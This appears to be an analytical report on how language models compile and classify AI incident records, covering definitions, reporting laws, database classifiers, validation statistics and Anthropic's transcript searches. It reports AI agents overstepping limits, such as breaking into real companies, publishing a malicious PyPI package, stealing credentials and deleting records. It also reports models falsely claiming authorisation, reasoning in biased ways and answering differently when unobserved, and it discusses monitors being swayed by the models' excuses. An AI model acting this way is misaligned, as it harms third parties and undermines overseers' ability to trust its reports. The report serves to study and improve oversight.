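# Shared errors and leniency when AI systems compile the incident record of AI systems

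## How AI incidents are recorded, and where language models do the work

An AI incident record is the collected, summarised and classified account of harmful or unintended behaviour by AI systems. Editors and volunteers maintain public databases of reported harms, and developers publish accounts of what their own models did wrong. Much of the rest of the record is held inside companies, in logs of their models' runs. Regulators, insurers and safety researchers rely on the record to judge how AI systems fail and how badly.

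People used to do nearly all the work of compiling AI incident records, but language models now do a good part of it. They search logs for misbehaviour, summarise reports and sort them into categories. In this report, a recorder is a model or person doing this work, and the recorded system is the one whose behaviour they describe. A model used as a recorder often comes from the same developer as the recorded system, and sometimes the two are the same model. Such a model may overlook the recorded system's errors, accept its excuses or judge it too leniently.

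### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm, or a near miss that could have done so. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, defines the term through examples, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, a trading algorithm setting off a market crash, or a face-recognition system leading to an innocent person's arrest. The organisers ask people to submit an event whenever they are unsure whether it qualifies.

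That approach suits products that hurt somebody. It works less well for agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line), because an agent can overstep its limits long before anyone gets hurt. In October 2026, three US agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, defined a "control incident" to cover this case in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. A control incident happens when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby breaks the limits its operator set on the task or undermines human oversight. It counts even if no outsider notices any effect. If an attacker planted the instruction, for instance in a web page that the agent read, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and so as a different kind of event.

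California's law is narrower and covers only "critical safety incidents". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds: model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materializes, a loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. One record can therefore include an event that another leaves out.

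### One incident, from log to regulator

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay of roughly two months.

Detecting the incidents was the slow part. Inside a company, the raw material is the transcript, a log of a model's instructions, reasoning, actions and their results. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers, and it often includes the model's own account of why an action is fine. Someone has to read all this and see that something went wrong. Companies also use monitors, which are models or programs that read another system's activity and flag what looks harmful. Other cases come from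 outside the company. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, traces public knowledge of the recent incidents to independent research, government evaluators, the AI firms themselves and the companies that their agents had breached. A public database starts from news stories and submissions.

A broad search for incidents will also turn up duplicates, tests that went as planned and oddities without consequences. The recorder then has to filter these out without discarding real incidents. Government offices that receive reports face the same problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) counts the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's regime for years.

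The recorder then writes a summary of what is left. In its own summary, published on 9 October, Anthropic confirmed several incidents, including the Philadelphia incident, but gave no details about the other government agencies involved (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Outside readers seldom see the transcript, so they usually don't learn what a summary leaves out.

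Classification gives the event a type and perhaps a severity. A false tip that nobody asked for looks like a control incident under the federal definition. It may not qualify under California's list, because the published accounts mention neither injury nor major property damage.

The number of incidents in a record depends on how events are grouped. In another episode from the same disclosure, a model could not load a practice copy of a visa form, found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, once in May and 19 times in August. One could enter that as twenty incidents, as two, or as a single recurring failure, and a chart of incidents per month would look quite different depending on the choice.

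In the final stage, people use the record. Hoefer names evaluators, who want actual behaviour to test for, along with standards bodies, insurers, courts and policymakers. However, CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests. The reports go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted, and from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services is to produce a report about them.

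### Who must report to whom

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report some incidents. In California, developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found that no breakout by an AI agent had yet clearly met that definition. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This requirement was first seriously tested after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a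 test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach is disputed. Fischer and Presta call it unclear, because the breach caused none of the harms listed in the Act, and the European Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

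The US federal government has demanded incident reports but has not yet written a rule requiring them. On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues found no penalties or means of enforcement in the statement. A Pentagon official is designing the reporting process, and the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary. *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a task force meeting on 12 November that discussed standards and announced no new mandate. GovAI criticises the state and EU rules. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold, and the EU does not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons across the industry. GovAI wants regulators to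 extend the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and to require independent investigations of serious incidents. It also asks for more reliable attribution of actions to particular agents, rules on what data developers must preserve, a trial of legal protection for candid early reports, and repair plans with follow-up. Attribution and data preservation matter most to whoever records an incident, because without them the recorder may have no data to read or no way to tell which agent acted.

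### Why language models do the reading

Language models are used to record AI incidents because of the volume of material. On the AI Incident Database's list of contributors, the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has 3,336 report contributions. All anonymous contributors together have 934, and the next named person has 417. Atherton is one of two incident editors listed on the site. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* described the databases as dependent on reports from citizens, data entry by volunteers and irregular donations. That can work for newspaper stories about harm, but it is unlikely to keep up with agents, because every run leaves a transcript. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), and an agent system that Meta launched in September quickly passed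 four million users.

Language models are now used at several stages of recording incidents. In detection and filtering, they act as monitors, and Anthropic used them to search its own past transcripts for incidents. In reconstruction and summary, investigators of the Hugging Face breach used OpenAI's models to help establish what OpenAI's agents had done. In classification, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database, whose editors are still people. Incident counts are based on such classifications, so a model's classification errors carry over into the statistics.

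NIST, NSA and CISA list validating monitors as a separate practice from monitoring. That seems right, because a recorder can fail too, and some of its failures leave very little trace.

### Missed incidents and false alarms

A false alarm is an entry that should not be in the record, because the behaviour was harmless or the operator had asked for it. A missed incident is a real one that never gets into the record. False alarms are usually noticed because somebody reads what the recorder flagged, but nobody reads the rest, where any missed incidents would be, since the recorder was meant to save people from reading it.

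False alarms are much easier to find than missed incidents, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company has a million transcripts and 100 of them contain an incident. The recorder catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand clean transcripts, or about 1,000 in total. A team that reads all of the roughly 1,080 flagged transcripts will find every false alarm and can calculate that about 7% of the flags are correct. The 20 missed incidents are among about 999,000 unread transcripts, or roughly one in 50,000. If the team reads a random thousand of those, it has about a 2% chance of finding a missed incident. It cannot calculate the share of incidents that the recorder catches, because it does not know that there were 100.

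Outsiders are in an even weaker position. THE Journal warns its readers, who buy AI products, that a problem may have occurred even if there is no public report of it. OpenAI similarly cautions that its own disclosures do not establish how often its models misbehave. A victim, such as a breached company, can sometimes supply the missing evidence, but there is no victim to complain when an agent switches off a safeguard inside its developer's own test environment.

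### Five ways an AI recorder can fail

A missing entry looks the same whatever caused it, and an entry that is too mild often does too. There are at least five possible causes. The examples here are hypothetical.

- Coverage gap: nobody put the material before the recorder. A company searches the transcripts of its evaluations but not those of its training runs, where an agent had copied a password.
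- Ordinary error, which falls on all systems alike: the recorder overlooks one destructive command deep in a long log, and would have overlooked it whichever company's agent had issued it.
- Shared error: the recorder makes the same mistake as the recorded system. An agent takes a live government website for a practice copy, and the recorder, reading the transcript, takes it for one too.
- Leniency that depends on whose behaviour is at issue: the recorder labels a deleted backup "sabotage" when a competitor's agent did it and "an honest slip" when its own developer's agent did.
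- Being swayed by reasoning in the material: an agent writes in its chain of thought that the user would surely have approved, and the recorder repeats this in the summary as a fact.

These failures distort the record in different ways, so each needs its own test. A better recorder would not fix a coverage gap. Ordinary error makes every developer's total too low, but comparisons between developers still hold if the error falls evenly. Leniency makes those comparisons unreliable.

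Shared error and leniency are easy to confuse because both favour the recorder's own model family (models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry). A recorder that shares an error misses the problem, while a lenient one notices it but rates it as less serious. One way to distinguish them is to present the same transcript under another developer's name. If the verdict becomes harsher, the name influenced it. If the recorder still mistakes the live website for a practice copy, the name did not cause that error. The test is imperfect because a model might recognise output from its own family by style alone.

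The natural way to test the influence of reasoning is to remove the chain of thought and ask again. This failure can occur even when the models are unrelated, because a plausible excuse can still be persuasive. Matias and Zhang also think the excuses may be deceptive. They argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outcomes, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific method for minimising the problem.

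Shared errors also make a second recorder less useful for estimating how many incidents were missed. Suppose the company from the invented example runs a second recorder, which also catches 80 of the 100 incidents. If the two recorders err independently, they will have about 64 catches in common, and the company can estimate the true total as 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many marked fish appear in the next catch. The company then knows that some incidents are still missing. If the second recorder misses exactly the same incidents as the first, they will have all 80 catches in common, and the company will get an estimate of 80 × 80 / 80 = 80 and wrongly conclude that it has found every incident.

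## Language models as classifiers in public incident databases

Public incident databases are easier to check than company logs, because anyone can compare an entry with the articles behind it. The AI Incident Database's editors have software to help them match reports, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker then uses a language model to rate those entries. The OECD runs a separate monitor in which language models select and classify the news.

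### What the news leaves out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions an incident has to meet before any of these models can read about it. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it has to survive, the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of the remaining incidents met each successive condition, only about 12% would meet all six. Sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers is most likely to meet them all. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever having named the pattern.

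Editors can fill some of these gaps by searching more thoroughly. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes working backwards through local news from Kosovo to collect incidents that media elsewhere had largely ignored. The search produced a cluster of entries, and Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. The Kosovan incidents had been missing because of a gap in coverage, which a better classifier would not have fixed.

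### Matching reports to known incidents

One event can produce dozens of articles, and editors at the AI Incident Database decide which ones belong together. Since 2022 they have had a tool that looks for duplicates. Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson built it on Longformer, a language model for long documents, and described it in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (2022). The tool turns roughly the first 2,000 words of an article into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then compares this with an average vector for each known incident using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The developers tested it by taking reports out of the database one at a time and checking whether it could match them to their own incidents. It matched about 94% of them correctly, but was less reliable for short texts and possibly for incidents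 with few reports.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tried newer models on the same task. The best model put the right incident among its top three suggestions for 98% of test reports, or 77% when it had only the titles. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test did not measure how often a model files a new incident under an old one, which would leave the new incident out of the count. Russo and colleagues also did not try their system in the editors' daily work.

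### How the MIT tracker rates incidents

The tracker classifies incidents once the editors have finished. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original design, which calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model reads the reports, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns categories of risk and cause. In the second, it rates how severe each harm was, using only the structured list of harms because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles contributed to misclassifications. The tracker also stores a short justification for every decision, so that people can investigate an odd rating.

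Using two calls gives little protection against missed harms. If Claude overlooks a harm in the first call, the second call cannot rate it, because it does not include the original text. Separating the calls could reduce leniency, though. If the list leaves out the developer's name, the name cannot directly affect the severity rating, although it can still affect what the first call lists. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had severity ratings that differed from a human's by one or two points.

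The company Arcola AI now supplies the pipeline for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The tracker uses the ratings in its published statistics. It puts 3% of incidents at the "unacceptable" level of the EU's AI Act (meaning the Act would prohibit the system) and 35% at "high risk". The two lower levels are limited and minimal risk.

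### How the OECD monitor selects and classifies news

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a fully automated process. Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles into events and passes on about 1,000 events a day that involve AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reads summaries of these events and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then labels the rest as incidents (the AI system led to actual harm), hazards (it plausibly could) or unrelated. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label, so an event becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe one.

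Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles. It also decides whether the event belongs with any of the ten most similar entries already in the monitor. The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards identified each day, about 10 and about 30, so 1% to 3% of the events become entries. The public list does not include the discarded events, so readers cannot check them for missed incidents.

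Duplicate entries are easier to spot. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and later articles are likely to start a new entry. As a result, it has at least six entries for the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, from the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) on 20 July to its *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) on 6 August. A further entry on 19 August, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), counts the pause in development as another incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the breach in one entry with 12 reports.

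Duplicates can distort a count badly. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns.

Some labels are also doubtful. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had an entry that merged real cyberattacks on Canadian government services with a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network. The simulated break-in is counted as realised harm in the AI-written justification. Another entry, the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), covers an outage of under an hour that, according to its justification, led to no reports of injury, rights violations or other significant harm.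 OpenAI's models have therefore rated both an OpenAI system and a competitor's too harshly. These look like ordinary errors, though two cases are too few to rule out leniency.

### The June 2026 validation

The main test of the tracker is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), a pilot study with ten incidents. The team took one incident from each of the seven domains in its risk taxonomy and one more from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the incidents separately, using the same instructions as the models and no outside information. Their agreement at this stage was the human baseline. They then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels.

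The team scored eight models against the consensus: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; OpenAI's GPT 5.2; Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B; and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time. Each model applied five taxonomies.

| Taxonomy | What the rater decides | Ratings in the sample | Models compared with the human baseline, original prompt |
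|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious the harm was, for each of ten types of harm | 100 | Several met or exceeded it |
| EU AI Act risk level | Which of the Act's four levels applies | 10 | Much worse; four of the eight scored below chance |
| Causal | Who or what caused the harm, whether on purpose, and at what stage | 30 | All eight exceeded it |
| Domain | Which of seven broad risk areas applies | 10 | Most were close to it |
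| Subdomain | Which of 24 narrower risk areas applies | 10 | Some fell short by about one incident |

The study used two measures of agreement. Exact match is the share of ratings on which two raters chose the same category. It was the main measure for the causal, domain and subdomain taxonomies, whose categories have no natural order. Severity and EU risk level do have an order, and on those a near miss is better than a wild one. For these two the study also used quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

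κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (chance disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average squared distance between the two ratings of each incident. A difference of one level counts as 1, two levels as 4 and three levels as 9. The chance disagreement is the same average over every possible pairing of one rater's ratings with the other's, regardless of which incident they belong to. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value.

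Exact match and kappa can give very different results. Suppose two raters each put nine of ten incidents at level 3 and one at level 2, but pick different incidents for level 2. They match on eight of ten, so exact match is 80%. Two incidents differ by one level, so the observed disagreement is 2/10 = 0.2. By chance, one rater would choose 3 and the other 2 in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairings, and the reverse in another 9%, so the chance disagreement is 0.18. Kappa is 1 − 0.2/0.18, or about −0.11. When nearly all ratings are the same, raters would often match by chance, so exact match can be high even when kappa is low.

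The two human reviewers had a kappa of only 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on EU risk level, which are "fair" and "moderate" agreement by a common rule of thumb. On EU risk level, Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all scored below zero. These scores are poor, but as the example shows, a few disagreements can be enough to produce them. Across all model and prompt combinations, 43% of the errors on EU risk level overstated the risk and 57% understated it.

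The team then revised the prompt for EU risk level. Claude Opus 4.6 read the reasoning behind each model's ratings, especially ratings that differed from the consensus, and proposed five clarifications. The team tested each clarification separately, then all five together. Opus 4.6 with the combined prompt did best overall and matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same rating on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

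The MIT AI Risk Initiative now tells the tracker's users that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. Elsewhere on the site, it still warns that it has not completed a systematic validation study.

### What ten incidents can support

The warning is closer to the truth. If a model matches the consensus on 8 of 10 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. This comes from the Wilson formula, a standard choice for small samples:

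[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 10 and z = 1.96, the Wilson score interval is (0.992 ± 0.314)/1.384, or about 0.49 to 0.94. The model might therefore agree with the experts anywhere from half the time to nearly always. With 80 matches out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 0.71 and 0.87. The study's 100 severity ratings come from the same ten incidents, so they provide less information than 100 separate tests would. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges the uncertainty and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

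The human baseline is also easier to reach than it sounds. The study compares a model's agreement with the consensus to the two reviewers' agreement with each other before they talked. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time, they err independently, and their discussion always produces the right label. They agree with each other on only about 64% of incidents (0.8 × 0.8), but each agrees with the consensus on 80%. A model that matches the consensus 64% of the time would then reach the human baseline while making nearly twice as many errors as either reviewer. It would be fairer to compare the model with a third expert who wasn't part of the discussion.

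The 94% self-consistency figure does not measure accuracy, because a model that labelled every incident "high risk" would be 100% consistent and often wrong. Consistency reduces random noise, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases tend to cancel in comparisons between two periods. However, a bias in favour of one developer would not cancel if that developer's share of incidents changed.

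Revising and testing the prompts on the same incidents also inflates the score. The clarifications addressed mistakes that the models had made on these ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. Choosing the best of several prompts can also raise the top score by chance. If each of the six revised prompts had a 70% chance of rating any incident correctly, a single prompt would score nine or ten out of ten about 15% of the time. The best of six would do so about 62% of the time if their results were independent, but the real figure would be lower because the prompts overlap and are tested on the same incidents. The MIT team plans to run a larger study and hold back some human-reviewed incidents for testing.

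Opus 4.6 scored best under clarifications that it had proposed itself. Human reviewers had set the labels, and Opus was already one of the two strongest models with the original prompt, so its score does not imply that it rigged the result. But a model may follow instructions better when it has worded them itself, which is a separate problem from self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. The score is therefore evidence about Opus combined with a prompt based on its own proposals, and weaker evidence that Opus is the best classifier. To measure the effect of the wording, the team could have several models and a person each write clarifications, then test every classifier with every version on new incidents. If Opus led only with its own version, the wording would explain its lead.

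Mengesha and colleagues ran a similar check on an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to pick out incidents about injuries from autonomous vehicles and incidents about AI chatbots. On whether an incident matched the topic, the average unweighted kappa between the model and the human raters was 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 among the humans. On identifying the harmful event in the vehicle cases, however, it was 0.51 between the model and the humans and 0.80 among the humans. The check used three or four raters per topic and one run of the model, and Mengesha and colleagues call it a sanity check.

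### A test for leniency by developer

The MIT study did not compare ratings of incidents involving the classifier's own developer with ratings of other incidents. That comparison matters because the tracker uses Claude to rate incidents, including some that involve Claude. In one incident listed on the AI Incident Database's *Claude* page, Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company's production infrastructure during a security evaluation.

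A classifier could be lenient toward its own developer even if its over- and underestimates were split as evenly as those in the study. Suppose it made 100 errors, 25 of them on its own developer's incidents. If it rated 20 of those 25 too low, along with 37 of the other 75, the total would be 57 too low and 43 too high, as in the study. But 80% of its errors on its own developer's incidents would be underestimates, compared with 49% of the rest. The study's figures also pool models from several developers, and the models' biases could cancel out.

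A proper test of leniency would use incidents involving several developers' systems and have human experts rate their severity from reports with the names removed. Suppose Claude's severity ratings were on average 0.2 points below the experts' for other developers' incidents and 0.6 points below for Anthropic's. The extra 0.4 points would suggest leniency towards Anthropic. Classifiers from other developers should rate the same incidents, because Anthropic's might be harder to rate. If every classifier rated them 0.6 points too low, leniency towards one's own developer would not explain the gap. Using several classifiers is feasible for thousands of incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models from different developers to classify 6,639 incidents and treated disagreement as a sign of low confidence.

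The researchers could then have the classifier rate each report again under another developer's name. The reports should be invented or more recent than the classifier's training data, because it might recognise famous incidents even with the name changed. If the differences between the two ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the researchers would need about 125 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of a quarter of a point. With ten pairs, they could reliably detect only an average shift of about 0.9 points or more.

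Tests should cover both of the tracker's calls, because leniency could enter through the summary. If the first call summarized "broke into a company's servers" as "reached an unintended system", the second call might rate the milder description accurately. The causal ratings need checking too, since a lenient classifier could leave the severity rating unchanged but attribute the harm to a human instead of the AI.

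## Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Public databases depend on incidents that somebody has disclosed. In July 2026 Anthropic used AI agents to search its own logs for undisclosed incidents. Six weeks later it reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and that its first explanation of the incidents had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

### The July review

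Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so waiting for victims to complain would probably not have revealed these cases.

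All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A company called Irregular built the exercises. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target. It then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, attacked it, downloaded user data and deleted records. Four runs of the exercise attacked this company, and Anthropic counts them as one incident.
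- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It looked for alternatives, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into a company's systems. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

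The PyPI case soon appeared in the AI Incident Database. The database's *Claude Mythos 5* page dates it to 30 July, the day Anthropic announced it, although it happened earlier. A chart based on that date would show when Anthropic disclosed the incident rather than when it occurred.

### The missing transcripts

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that the July search had missed. The models in these runs had also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of the set found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular had built that exercise too, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

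Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the evaluation software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. It eventually broke into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information.

The July review covered 141,006 transcripts, but the January transcript was not among them. Anthropic attributes the omission to its use of an "agentic search", in which AI agents decide where to look. It chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

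Nothing published shows that a shared error caused the gap. Opus 4.6 mistook a third party's machine for part of the exercise, but the scan identified the incident once Anthropic included the transcript. The search also included the other three incidents, although their prompts, like this one's, falsely said there was no internet access. This is evidence against an earlier shared error, in which the search agents believed that statement, as the models they were investigating had, and skipped those exercises.

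### Searching 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as many evaluations outside cybersecurity, reinforcement learning environments and logs of subagents (agents that work for other agents). The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would take one person about 850 working years at ten minutes each.

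The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is mildly reassuring, because a scan that caught only half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, assuming each detection was independent. But Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the scan, and all of them came from one partner's exercises, so they are an easier test than unknown incidents of other kinds.

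Claude never reviewed the other 472 million transcripts because the first stage did not pass them on, and Anthropic did not report checking a sample of them. Many presumably contain nothing of interest, but the first stage selected for internet access, and an agent can do harm without it. For example, if an agent switched off a monitor or deleted a colleague's files on an internal network, its transcript might contain no public address, in which case Claude would not see it.

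The reported count of four also leaves out milder events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an earlier check of recent internal evaluations, in which the company found that models had used various misconfigurations in their test environments. None of these cases had led to a break-in outside. They could still qualify as near misses, which GovAI wants developers to report.

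On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations during the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for these tests. This incident is not one of the four, and it came to light through AISI rather than Anthropic's search.

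### How the explanation changed

In July Anthropic wrote that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulations. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and so mostly blamed the test set-up. But it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish the package. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

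By 31 August Anthropic had become more doubtful and suspected motivated reasoning. In September it concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and a reckless model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic now thought it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

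In the July account, reasoning in the material influenced the record. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic repeated this as the explanation. This is not evidence that an AI recorder was lenient, because Anthropic has not published whether people or models drafted the analysis, and people can also accept a model's justification.

### The evidence for the correction

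Anthropic's researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed each tool output from the run (what the computer returned after an action) to a separate instance of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript. These fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. It treated the evidence as part of a simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored the question of whether it was real. The gap was smaller for the research model. Fresh instances judged 66% of its evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

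This result matters for recorders because the fresh instances were the same model as the recorded system and mostly did not repeat its mistake. The context of the run made the difference. But the gap between 79% and 1% does not by itself prove bias, because part of it could come from the prompt's false statement about internet access. The fresh instances had not read that statement, and anyone who has been told that a network is sealed should want stronger evidence before deciding that it is real.

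Resampling gives better evidence. The researchers went back to a chosen point in the transcript, edited what the model had just seen and reran it from there many times. In one test, they added signs of a real system, such as production certificate details, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had found the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, doubting that should have made attacks rarer.

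The July explanation was still partly right. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went on to publish the package by its original route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Without that certainty, a high chance of harming somebody had not stopped the attack.

A reminder to stay within the task's scope worked well only if it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three turns since then. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue what it was already doing also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

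The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400, even though signs that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout.

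The model's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to saying there was no risk. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report, but it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that read the model's internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive.

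Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It already knew that the target was real, so the error to correct was its assumption that it had permission. When asked during the attack, it said in 89% of cases that the company was real, but in 75% it claimed to have authorisation. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that no one had. In reruns, it engaged with the real website about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a years-old business hardly changed that rate, but a banner forbidding access cut it to about 23%.

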